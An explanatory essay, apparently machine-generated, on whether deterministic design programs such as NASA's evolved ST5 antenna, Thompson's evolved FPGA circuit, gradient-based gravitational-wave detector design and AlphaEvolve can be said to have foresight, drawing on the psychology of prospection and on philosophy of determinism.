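# Can a deterministic machine that designs devices have foresight?

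## What does the question ask?

A design program is a computer program that outputs the specification of a device, such as the shape of an antenna or the wiring of a circuit. Some have produced working devices whose form the programmers did not predict and could not fully explain afterwards. These cases raise the question of whether a machine that follows fixed steps can have foresight, or whether all the foresight belongs to the people who wrote the program. Philosophy of mind, the psychology of future thinking, computer science and patent law each deal with part of this question, often under different names.

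Suppose an engineer needs a small antenna. She gives a program the frequency, the largest size that will fit in the housing, and the directions in which the antenna must radiate. She also enters a number, called the seed, which determines every "random" choice the program makes. The program generates candidate shapes, computes how well each would meet the specification, alters the better ones, and repeats the process. It eventually produces a design for a crooked piece of wire unlike any antenna in her textbooks. She builds it, and it works. If she enters the same specification and seed on the same computer, the program produces the same design. Did the program foresee the antenna?

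### Four questions in one

Two people can disagree about the answer because each has a different question in mind. One may be asking whether anything inside the machine represented the antenna, or what the antenna would do, before the finished design appeared. The answer depends partly on what counts as the outcome. From the start the machine held a description of the performance the engineer required, but it had no description of the crooked shape until that shape appeared among the candidates. A songwriter starting a song for a funeral is in a similar position, because she knows what the song must do but not yet how it goes. A rule that denies the machine foresight because the shape was missing at the start would deny it to her as well.

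A representation can also exist without affecting the result. A driver may have a map of the road ahead open on the passenger seat but follow the car in front, so that her turns do not depend on the map. Whether a representation guided the result is therefore a separate question. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for studying how language models represent possible futures, distinguishes future-directed content, the computation that builds it, and the content's causal contribution to a choice. Each needs its own evidence. Behaviour alone will not supply it, because a driver might turn left after comparing two routes, from a stored response to a familiar place, or by following some local rule, and an observer would see the same turn each time.

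Another issue is whether the goal belongs to the machine. A courier acts in order to deliver a parcel, even though somebody else chose the destination. In the antenna case, the engineer wrote the specification, so one may doubt that meeting it was the program's own aim. But employees also work to specifications they did not write, so anyone who applies this doubt only to the machine needs a principle that separates the two cases.

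The last question is whether the machine experienced anything while it ran. Sion notes that human thought about future events can be conscious, but a computation can represent future consequences without involving any experience.

The answers can differ for the same person. Someone who assembles a wardrobe by following the instructions one step at a time, without looking at the picture on the box, has a goal of her own and is conscious throughout, but no representation of the finished wardrobe guides the individual steps.

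### The basic terms

Foresight here means representing a possible future state and using that representation to guide present action. A man who expects rain and takes an umbrella has foresight. Dark clouds do not, although they mean rain in the way that smoke means fire. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, gives clouds and smoke as examples of the simple kind of meaning found in nature, and adds that theories that try to build mental content from such regularities have had great difficulty with misrepresentation. The man can be wrong about the rain, but it is hard to see how the clouds could be.

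Envisaging an outcome means having it in mind before it exists, as when a couple in a furniture shop think of a sofa in their own living room. It is disputed whether this requires conscious imagery. The ability may also have separate parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes recent work that distinguishes retrieving and recombining remembered details from placing the result in time. On that view, the couple could put together the scene with the sofa without yet thinking of it as in the future.

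Look-ahead is narrower. It means computing the consequences of possible actions before choosing one, like a chess player who works out that if she takes the pawn she will lose her bishop. A driver who brakes at a red light out of habit isn't looking ahead in this sense. Sion points to a case in between, in which a system stores predictions about which states tend to follow which, and so can choose flexibly without working through every path when it chooses.

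A process is deterministic if the previous state and the input together fix each new state, so that the same start and inputs always give the same result. A music box is one example. A process is unpredictable to a person who cannot work out its result in advance. A process can be both. Few people can say what two twelve-digit numbers multiply to, though a calculator gives the same product every time. The engineer's antenna was unpredictable to her, but it may not have been unpredictable to everyone.

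Teleology is explanation by a goal or purpose. "She is running because she wants to catch the bus" is a teleological explanation, unlike an account of her nerves and muscles. According to Sion, a future state can affect a present computation only through information available now, which rules out backward influence in any thought about the future. So if the runner's goal explains her running, it does so through something in her at the time, even though the explanation can seem to make the bus at 8:05 the cause of her running at 8:03.

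Intentionality is the property of being about something. A shopping list, for example, is about bread and milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them, and also attributes contents to the words and drawings people use to convey their thoughts. CARTA's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the term with intending to do something. A memory of last summer has intentionality because it is about that summer, but it involves no intention to do anything.

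### Simulation, prediction, intention and planning

Psychologists call the ability to represent what might happen in the future "prospection". Because the term is so broad, *A taxonomy of prospection* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2014) divided it into four modes. *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2016) restated the scheme, and one of its examples, remembering to pick up bread on the way home from work, extends to all four.

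| Mode | What it consists in | The case of the bread |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Building a detailed representation of a possible future | Picturing the bakery at six o'clock |
| Prediction | Estimating how likely an outcome is, or how one will react to it | Judging that the rye will have sold out |
| Intention | Setting a goal | Deciding to bring bread home |
| Planning | Identifying the steps to a goal and putting them in order | Leaving early, then taking the bus that passes the shop |

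Each mode ranges from episodic, which concerns particular events in one's own life, to semantic, which concerns general states of the world. The future performance of an antenna is closer to the semantic end.

Some of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. Szpunar and colleagues describe an amnesic patient who could not reliably say what he might do in the future but could still think about problems the world might face, such as global warming. Another patient, who had lost part of his left temporal lobe to epilepsy surgery, showed the reverse pattern. People with damage to the frontal lobes do badly on planning tasks such as the Tower of London, in which they move beads between pegs to match a target arrangement.

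These cases are stronger evidence for a distinction between personal and general thinking about the future than for distinctions among the four modes. Szpunar and colleagues say that much less is known about whether patients with frontal lobe damage, who plan poorly, can still produce useful simulations and predictions. Healthy people tend to use the modes together. When participants described how they would carry out a mock shopping trip, they mentioned simulation, prediction and forming intentions. For now, the four modes are better supported as a set of definitions than as separate mechanisms.

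The definitions matter for machines because a machine can meet one without meeting the next. A weather model simulates and predicts but doesn't set goals or plan. A satellite navigator arranges the steps to a destination that the driver chose. In the antenna case, computing how a candidate wire would radiate looks like simulation, and the resulting score looks like a prediction of how the wire would perform. The specification takes the place of an intention, but the engineer supplied it. Whether the run includes any planning depends on the details of the program.

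Representing a goal also differs from having one, as two uses of "intention" show. *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* applies the four modes to an upcoming meeting and uses "intention" to include working out what the people at the meeting want. Szpunar and colleagues use the word for the act of setting a goal. A program might work out what people want without setting a goal itself.

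One could object that the taxonomy does not apply to programs, since it refers to mental representations and mental acts. Sion applies it to language models and answers this objection by looking only for a functional kind of representation, without offering a full psychological description. Other accounts have different requirements. According to *What are the essential cognitive requirements for prospection (thinking about the future)?*, many theorists hold that prospection requires episodic memory, the memory of lived experiences. If they are right, a program without such memories cannot have prospection, however good its simulations are.

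In engineering, *Thinking Ahead* (Gong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines "foresight intelligence" for self-driving cars as something beyond short-term prediction. It depends on a structured model of the present situation, simulation of what would happen under various conditions, and evaluation of those futures against a goal. One question in the paper's test is what would most likely happen if the car turned left on a constant radius during the next three seconds. The model produces an answer in words and does not steer the car. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model represents a future, but it does not show whether that representation would guide any driving.

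### Seeds, sampling and repeatability

The engineer's program makes random choices yet repeats itself exactly because those choices are pseudo-random. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic procedure that produces numbers which behave like random draws for practical purposes. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the same seed and the same sequence of draws give the same numbers. Similarly, two people who open a printed table of random digits at the same line will read the same digits, even though neither could have guessed them. Once the engineer has typed the seed, every "random" alteration in the run is determined.

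Language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, make the matter less tidy. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", a setting that makes the distribution flatter when it is high and more peaked when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program divides the line from 0 to 1 into consecutive segments of these lengths, draws a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose segment contains it. A draw of 0.70 would pick the second token. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 0.869. At T = "zero", the program normally skips the draw and picks the top token every time.

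Sampling alone does not prevent repetition. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt and seed, they compute the same probabilities and draw the same token. Both then continue from the same text, so every later token matches too. This holds if the arithmetic comes out identically in both copies, which it may not on deployed systems.

Computers store most such numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of addition matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The company attributes varying output to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, the batch size changes with the load, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This shifts the scores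 very slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, and all the later text builds on the changed token. For the ordinary running of language models, the company disputes a common explanation that output varies because the many cores of a graphics processor finish in no fixed order. It points out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on such a processor, gave exactly the same result every time.

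*The Unseen Variable* describes a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. When the software kept the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar system that is about 34% slower on average and also accepts a seed for each request, so that even sampled text repeats. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such results that exact repeatability is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

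Deterministic output is not yet the norm. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the same prompt giving different text when run alone and in a batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) challenges the assumption that zero temperature, a fixed seed and one request at a time together guarantee the same output. Programs that consult outside sources, such as web pages, also vary because those sources can change, even if the seed is fixed.

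Whether such a system is deterministic depends partly on what counts as its input. Thinking Machines Lab observes that the server always returns the same answers when given exactly the same set of requests. A single user sees only her own prompt and can neither observe nor control the other people's requests that may affect her answer. The case is simpler for an engineer with one program, one seed and one computer.

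### What depends on the answer

The most practical thing at stake is credit. People usually give more credit to a designer who had the result in mind than to someone who found it by accident, and a patent has to name an inventor. If nobody foresaw the crooked wire, it is unclear what the engineer did to earn credit beyond asking for an antenna and recognising a good one.

Blame raises a related difficulty. Suppose the antenna interferes with equipment in a nearby hospital. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that moral evaluation is mainly concerned with intentional actions, yet people are sometimes rightly blamed for harm they did not intend, as when a drunk driver injures someone by accident. So the engineer would not be cleared just because she neither intended nor expected the interference. It would also matter whether she should have checked for it, and she may have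 more reason to check when she cannot predict the program's results.

Moral status, meaning whether a thing's interests count for their own sake, depends on different facts. Many philosophers connect it with the capacity for experience, and some forms of agency may also matter. Sion treats consciousness, sentience and agency as separate subjects of inquiry and does not take representing future outcomes as evidence of moral status. A design program could therefore deserve some of the credit for an antenna without having moral status.

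## How does a machine design a device, and what does it represent in advance?

The engineer's antenna program, which keeps altering its better candidates, uses evolutionary search. Other design programs follow a gradient, a calculation of which small changes would improve the score. Some are neural networks that take a specification and output a design in one pass. In the newest kind, a language model writes candidates and revises them after tests.

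These programs differ in how much they compute about a device before it exists. To judge whether a program has foresight, we have to identify what in it represents the requirement and the unbuilt device, and whether it compares possible futures before continuing.

### An antenna scored in a simulator

Lee Spector, a computer scientist who has evolved quantum computing circuits, explained in The Engineer that the user of an evolutionary search has to supply the ingredients of a design and a way to measure how good any design is. The program combines the ingredients at random and lets the better designs produce "children" by random changes and by swapping parts. Spector added that he could never have produced his circuits on his own.

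A NASA team used this method to design an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites that studied the Earth's magnetosphere. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at about 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. Its gain, which measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction, had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis. An imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions has a gain of 0 dBic.

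The team decided beforehand that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next, so the program had to design only one arm. It stored each candidate arm as a branching list of drawing commands. One command laid a wire of a given length and thickness, and the others changed the direction of the next wire. For example, "turn 30 degrees, then lay one centimetre of wire" describes a complete but very simple arm. The program followed the commands, copied the arm three times, and passed the whole shape to the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a simulator that computes how a wire structure would radiate.

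A scoring function then turned the simulated behaviour into a single number, F, with lower values for better antennas:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first term concerns the voltage standing wave ratio, which measures how much of the signal reflects back where the antenna joins its feed line. A ratio of 1 would be perfect, and the specification allowed up to 1.5 at the receiving frequency. The function counted any ratio below 1.1 as 1.1, because the team saw no need to push further. It left ratios between 1.1 and 1.25 unchanged and added twice any excess above 1.25, so a ratio of 1.5 counted as 1.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.0. It treated the transmitting ratio the same way, with a stricter limit of 1.15, and multiplied the two results. The second term started at 1 and grew with every shortfall below a gain of 0.5 dBic in the sampled directions. The third also started at 1 and grew by 0.1 for each direction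 in which the gain was not above zero. The best possible score was therefore 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21. The program represented the requirement only through the fixed four-arm format and this formula, which contained nothing about satellites or orbits.

The program simulated each candidate repeatedly, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thicknesses to imitate imprecise manufacture, and kept the worst score. Lohn and colleagues call this score a "conservative estimate" of how well the antenna would perform if someone built it. The estimate is about an antenna that doesn't exist yet, and unlike the dark clouds, it can be wrong. The team allowed for this by aiming for 0.5 dBic when the mission needed only 0. To save computing time, they also replaced the satellite's body in the simulation with an infinite metal plane, then checked the good designs on a plane of realistic size.

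The branching version of the search kept a population of 200 candidates. A second version kept 50, allowed no branches, and described a four-segment arm by the 12 coordinates of its points. The team built the best antenna from each. The branching one, ST5-3-10, met the mission's requirements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lohn and colleagues describe it as organic-looking and doubt that an expert would have produced it. Its list of commands had up to a dozen turns in a row where two would have been enough. Someone who already had the finished shape in mind is unlikely to have described it that way, so the extra turns are probably left over from the search.

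Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that during the flight tests of ST5-3-10, the mission changed to a different launch vehicle and a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to radiate at angles within 40 degrees of its axis. Four identical arms leave a dead spot along the axis because of their symmetry, so further searching in the old format would have been useless. The engineers worked this out themselves. They switched to a single unbranched arm and rewrote the scoring function, and within a month they had a new prototype. On 22 March 2006, ST5 launched with this antenna, the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventionally designed antennas reached 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna together reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%.

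Lohn told SpaceNews that the team gave the program the antenna's required performance, and that the first design took about ten hours of computing. During those hours the program computed how unbuilt antennas would radiate, and the results determined which candidates had descendants. If a simulation counts as a representation, this fits the definition of foresight given earlier. But the program could foresee only what the simulator and the format covered, and neither covered a change of orbit. An architect might likewise finish her drawings without foreseeing a change in building regulations.

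### A circuit scored on a chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used evolutionary search without a simulator. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. The search could use only a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, with no clock or outside components to time the tones. One cycle of either tone lasts very roughly 100,000 times longer than a signal takes to pass through a cell, and many people thought the task impossible.

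Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the connections and functions of the hundred cells. The program began with 50 random strings. To score one, it wrote the bits to the chip, which turned the chip's corner into that circuit. A tone generator played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. Writing iₜ for the total from burst t, the score was:

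score = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. Each of the 49 had an average of 2.7 random bit changes. Testing a circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

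None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that, in Thompson's judgement, a digital designer would find absurd, and around generation 4,100 the last unwanted spikes disappeared. Thompson then looked for cells that he could freeze at a constant value without affecting the behaviour, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. He suggested that they acted through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

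The program made the circuit each string specified and measured its behaviour, without first computing what it would do. The score recorded how the circuit had just behaved, and only a person would treat it as a prediction of how the circuit would behave next week or on another chip. Such a prediction would also have been unreliable. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the run, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows.

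The search benefited from working without a forecast. Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the electronic and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Human designers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact. A simulator built on the same simplifications would have missed whatever the unconnected cells were doing, so the search could not have used their effects.

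Two evolutionary search programs can both produce devices that surprise the programs' makers, even if only one of them forecasts anything about a device. We therefore can't tell from a surprising device whether the program that produced it made forecasts.

### Following a gradient

Inverse design starts from the behaviour an engineer wants and works back to a structure. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) applied a gradient-based form of it to instruments that detect ripples in space-time. These detectors send laser light along arms several kilometres long and measure tiny changes in the arms' length.

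A gradient requires quantities that can change smoothly, but a detector's layout changes in discrete steps because a mirror is either present or absent. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts. To make the layout smoothly adjustable, Krenn and colleagues used a template, a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, in which every property is an adjustable number. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so changing the numbers can change the layout. The 3-by-3 grid has up to 187 such numbers and the 5-by-5 grid up to 463.

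A simulator called Finesse uses these numbers to compute how sensitive the detector would be at 100 frequencies. A loss function turns the result into a single score, which is lower for better designs, and adds penalties for faults such as too much laser power on a component. When the program used fewer than 100 frequencies, it often produced pathological designs, presumably because a detector could do well at the tested frequencies and badly between them.

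The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise or fall as each adjustable number changes. If x stands for the present settings, L for the loss and d for a small change, then:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · d

Suppose there are only two settings and the gradient of the loss is (−2, 1). Raising the first setting by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 should change the loss by (−2 × 0.1) + (1 × −0.1) = −0.3. The program can calculate this before it makes the change. Random mutation in the ST5 search involved no such calculation. The gradient gives a good estimate only close to the present settings.

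To avoid getting stuck, the program, named Urania, starts from thousands of settings and runs 1,000 optimisations in parallel. It is more likely to choose better designs as starting points, and it adds a little noise. It also deletes elements that don't affect the sensitivity. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade of the existing LIGO detectors. Krenn and colleagues had first optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager for each target, so the improvement had to come from new layouts, not just better tuning. The improvement is still a simulator's prediction, because nobody has built these kilometre-scale instruments.

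The losses barely fell for long periods, then dropped suddenly when the program reached a new strategy and exploited it. This pattern surprised the researchers, and nothing in the program as they describe it computed in advance when a drop would come.

Their journal article appeared in 2025. Adhikari recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" and looked like a mess. Even after cleaning up the designs, the team took months to understand what one of them did. It had an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The team concluded that the ring probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had pursued experimentally. Krenn says in the Max Planck Institute for the Science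 of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that he expects understanding what a machine has done to become a prominent part of scientists' work.

Engineers had met this problem before. In MIT Technology Review's *Unnatural Selection* (2005), Lohn said that his group often saw evolved designs that were "completely unintelligible". In the detector case, the difficulty was at least partly temporary. Krenn and colleagues could explain, for instance, why many of the designs feed each arm from its own laser. This arrangement responds to a gravitational wave as the existing detector does, but it can use two 36-watt lasers instead of one 152-watt laser. The program had computed the arrangement's sensitivity without explaining why it worked. People also sometimes calculate that a structure will stand before they understand why.

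An earlier program from Krenn's group contained a more literal description of its goal. According to Quanta Magazine, the group used it to design experiments that entangle particles of light, which means putting them in a shared quantum state. The researchers specified the state they wanted, and a function calculated how far the state produced by a candidate experiment would be from it. The program changed the experiment to reduce the difference to zero. Krenn was convinced that one of the resulting designs must be wrong, but a mathematical analysis showed that it would work, and in December 2024 a team in China reported building the experiment successfully.

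### One pass through a trained network

A network that outputs a design in one pass does most of its computing earlier. Suppose the engineer simulates 100,000 random antennas and records the shape x and the performance y of each. She then trains a neural network f to output the shape when given the performance, by adjusting the network so as to reduce the total error:

Σᵢ | f(yᵢ) − xᵢ |²

Once the network is trained, she enters the performance she wants, y\*, and it outputs a design, f(y\*). It does so almost at once, without generating alternative designs, scoring them or running the simulator.

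The network's input numbers represent the requirement, and its output numbers represent the unbuilt device. In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, Rovatsos distinguishes the predictions designers make while building a system from those the system makes while running. He also distinguishes explicit anticipation, in which a system uses a predictive model to consider alternatives, from implicit anticipation, which needs no such model. The engineer's simulator made 100,000 explicit forecasts before the network was first used. The network learned from these how performance relates to shape, but when it runs, it has no separate step for calculating how its own design would perform.

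This can lead the network to output a design that fails. If a wire bent to the left and the same wire bent to the right perform equally well, and a straight wire doesn't work at all, the training examples give two shapes for one performance. The output with the smallest squared error is their average, the straight wire. A program that simulated its proposal would detect the failure, but this network outputs the bad design just as it would a good one. The engineer can run the simulator on the result, but she is then adding a forecast that the network did not make.

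Rovatsos gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers first trained it on 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves, and then had it play millions of games against itself. During a game, it also evaluates the future positions to which a move is likely to lead. A one-pass design network has something like AlphaGo's training, but it does not evaluate alternatives.

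An experienced tailor who glances at a customer and takes down the right jacket may be doing the same thing as a network that designs devices. She compared many jackets with many customers years ago, and today she may not picture this jacket on this man at all. Most people would still say she knew it would fit. They might mean only that her choice was reliable, or they might suppose that something in her represented the fit without her noticing. Both possibilities exist for the network too. A printed table of specifications and shapes could return the same answers, so finding out whether the network's layers contain anything like a plan requires tests of its internal activity.

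### Language models that propose, test and revise

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines evolutionary search with language models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its workflow. A programmer supplies instructions for the task, a piece of starting code, and an evaluator that scores new code. The system puts earlier code and instructions into a prompt, and language models propose changes. It compiles and scores the results, then stores the top-ranked correct programs for use in later prompts. To keep the stored programs varied, it may maintain several separate populations, or consider features such as a program's length as well as its score.

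Most of this resembles the ST5 search, but the changes come from a different source. The ST5 program mutated designs at random, without using the specification, so the requirement affected the search only afterwards, through the scores. AlphaEvolve's language models receive a plain-language description of the goal along with earlier attempts, so the requirement can influence which changes the system proposes as well as which ones it keeps.

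Specifying the requirement may take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. As in the ST5 mission, people had to revise what they asked for in response to the results.

When a machine designs a device by writing code, whether scoring the design involves a forecast depends on what the code is for. If the product is an algorithm, the evaluator can run it, so the test is a measurement, like Thompson's. If the code describes a circuit, scoring it involves a forecast, because the circuit will not exist until a factory makes it. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) changed an arithmetic circuit for the company's own AI chips by rewriting its description in Verilog, a language that chip designers use, to remove some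 unnecessary bits. The change had to pass checks that the modified circuit would still compute the right results before the company included it in a forthcoming chip.

By the following year AlphaEvolve was in regular use for designing these chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says in it that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company put it directly into the silicon. The company is describing its own product and gives no technical details, and engineers may still be able to explain a circuit they find counterintuitive. Engineers can also analyse a design in their own working language more easily than a physicist can analyse hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

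Similar systems have multiplied. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *ArchAgent* (2026) applies the method to rules for deciding which data a processor should drop from its fast memory, and *GR-Evolve* (2026) applies it to programs that plan the routes of wires across a chip. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites other systems from 2026, including AdaEvolve, EvoX, KernelFoundry and K-Search. K-Search's full title refers to an "intrinsic world model" that evolves together with the code. Such a model would be relevant to foresight if it estimated where a change was likely to lead before the system tested it.

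Nothing in the basic AlphaEvolve loop requires that kind of estimate. A language model might propose a change because it has in some way predicted what the change would make possible, or because similar code often contains similar changes. The change gets the same score either way. Google DeepMind reports that one set of improvements to a method for finding matrix multiplication algorithms took 15 mutations. We can't tell from that number whether anything in the system represented the fifteenth mutation when the system made the first.

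### Forecasting the device and forecasting the search

Suppose a program has a mediocre antenna and can make one of two changes. Change A lengthens a wire. Change B adds a side branch that spoils the signal until a further change corrects the branch's length. Higher scores are better in this example.

| Change | Score now | Best score after one more change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 9 |

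A step-by-step improver compares the scores the antenna would have immediately after each change. It chooses change A, which scores 3, over change B, which scores 1, and one step later it has at most a 4. A two-step planner first computes the best score that could follow each change, which is 4 after A and 9 after B. It therefore chooses B, despite the lower immediate score, and ends with a 9.

Both programs can use the same simulator, and the simulator can be perfectly accurate. The improver correctly predicted that the antenna would score 3 after change A and 1 after change B. It went wrong only because it never computed what the next change could add. In the terms introduced earlier, it forecast how each change would affect the device but did not look ahead along its own search.

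Thompson encountered a real case like change A. With k₁ and k₂ both set to 1 in his scoring formula, a quirk in the measurement gave a small score to circuits that merely passed the input through to the output. He found that these useless circuits were an "inescapable local optimum", meaning that every small change to them made the score worse. The program did not get beyond them, so Thompson chose constants that gave such circuits a score of zero.

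Looking ahead takes a long time. There are 1,800 ways to change a single bit in any one of his circuits, and testing them all at five seconds each would take two and a half hours. Testing all of the roughly 1.6 million ways to change two bits would take 94 days. Planning also requires knowledge of what each change will do. Rovatsos notes that search methods like those used for route planning assume that the effects of each step are fully known, which is reasonable for roads between cities but not for unconnected cells on a chip.

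Evolutionary searches often reach the 9 without planning. If the population is large enough, the program may keep B alongside A, and one of B's descendants may happen to have the right correction. The random noise in Urania and the separate populations in some language-model systems serve a similar purpose. Someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that the program had made a sacrifice for a later gain. Thompson's run could be misread this way. At generation 1,100 the best circuit had an almost perfect response to the 1 kHz tone, and by generation 1,400 the best circuit no longer had it, though its successors went on to solve the whole task. This was not a sacrifice for a later gain, because the program always copied its best circuit into the next generation. Apart from measurement noise, a new type of circuit could take the lead only by scoring higher at that moment.

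A human designer is often in the improver's position. A structural engineer can calculate that a beam will carry its load without knowing which of her sketches she will abandon next week. We still say she foresees how the beam will behave, and it would be unfair to deny a program the same foresight just because it cannot predict its own next discovery. If she also sees that an ugly first version will make a much better second one possible, she has foreseen something more, and a program would need the planner's extra computation to do the same.

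| Method | What stands for the requirement | What stands for the unbuilt device | Does it compare possible futures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | A scoring function | A coded description, such as drawing commands or a string of bits | With a simulator, it compares how candidates would behave if built. With tests on a chip, it compares how circuits have just behaved. In neither case does it normally compute where a change will lead the search. |
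| Gradient-based inverse design | A loss function with penalties | Adjustable numbers in a template, and the behaviour a simulator computes from them | It compares simulated devices. For the search, it estimates only the effect of the next small change. |
| Trained network, one pass | The desired performance, entered as input | The numbers at the output, and possibly something in the network's internal activity | It has no explicit step for this when it runs. A simulator may have made the forecasts used in training. |
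| Language model with an evaluator | A description in words, and the evaluator | Code, such as the description of a circuit | The evaluator compares candidates by running or checking them. The language model may anticipate where a change will lead, but the basic loop does not require it. |

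## Does determinism rule out foresight?

Given the same specification and seed, the engineer's program produces the same crooked antenna every time. One might conclude that it foresaw nothing, since only one result was ever possible. In premises, the argument is:

1. Foresight requires open alternatives, meaning that more than one future is possible.
2. For a deterministic machine only one future is ever possible, because its present state and input fix its next state.
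3. Therefore a deterministic machine has no foresight.

Premise 2 is true by definition if "possible" means possible given the machine's exact state and input. Premise 1 is harder to assess. A foreseen event can be inevitable, since astronomers foresee eclipses that nobody can prevent, so the premise is more plausible as a claim about the action that foresight guides. If the state of the world a century ago settled that a man would take his umbrella this morning, his expectation of rain may seem to have made no difference.

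The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that people who reason this way confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that something will happen whatever anyone does. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason, he says, "Fatalism is determinism with you left out." In a deterministic world, what happens still depends on what people do, and what they do depends on what they know. The man's expectation of rain can be one of the causes of his taking the umbrella.

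### A possible future as an input

Mihai Nadin, in *Predictive and Anticipatory Computing*, defines anticipation as an action informed by a possible future state, which is nearly the same as foresight. He writes the idea as a formula:

current state = f(past state, current state, possible future state)

Nadin compares a stone and a cat of equal weight as they fall. Gravity acts on both, but the stone falls passively and always in the same way, while anticipation guides the cat's fall. He argues that an ordinary computer cannot carry out anticipatory computation because its past state determines its current one. To do so, it would have to be in two different states at once.

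An obvious reply is that a present model of the future can be enough for foresight. Suppose a program controls the heater in a greenhouse where seedlings die below 5 °C. The temperature is 12 °C and was 15 °C an hour ago. The program extends the trend, predicts 3 °C in three hours, and turns on the heater. A simple thermostat set to 5 °C would not have turned it on yet.

If x is the program's present state, including the readings, and m(x) is the forecast it computes from x, then:

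next state = f(x, m(x))

Since m(x) depends only on x, the next state does too, and the program is deterministic. Its calculation still took a possible future into account. The program could do this while in only one state because it stored the number 12 in one place and the number 3 in another.

In this case the heater kept the seedlings warm, so the 3 °C night never happened, and an event that never happens can't affect anything, backwards or forwards in time. The same is true of the bad landing that the cat avoids, so whatever guides the cat must be in the cat as it falls. Nadin himself rules out prescience and says that both prediction and anticipation start from perceiving reality.

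Nadin could answer that extending a trend is only prediction because it relies on past data, but the cat has no data from the future either. He also lists operation "in the non-deterministic realm" among the necessary conditions for anticipatory computing, but this requirement assumes the point in dispute. His account of robots seems less strict. Designers give a robot a forward model that predicts how the robot will move, and he credits some robots with "partial anticipatory properties", such as not performing an action if the outcome will be harmful.

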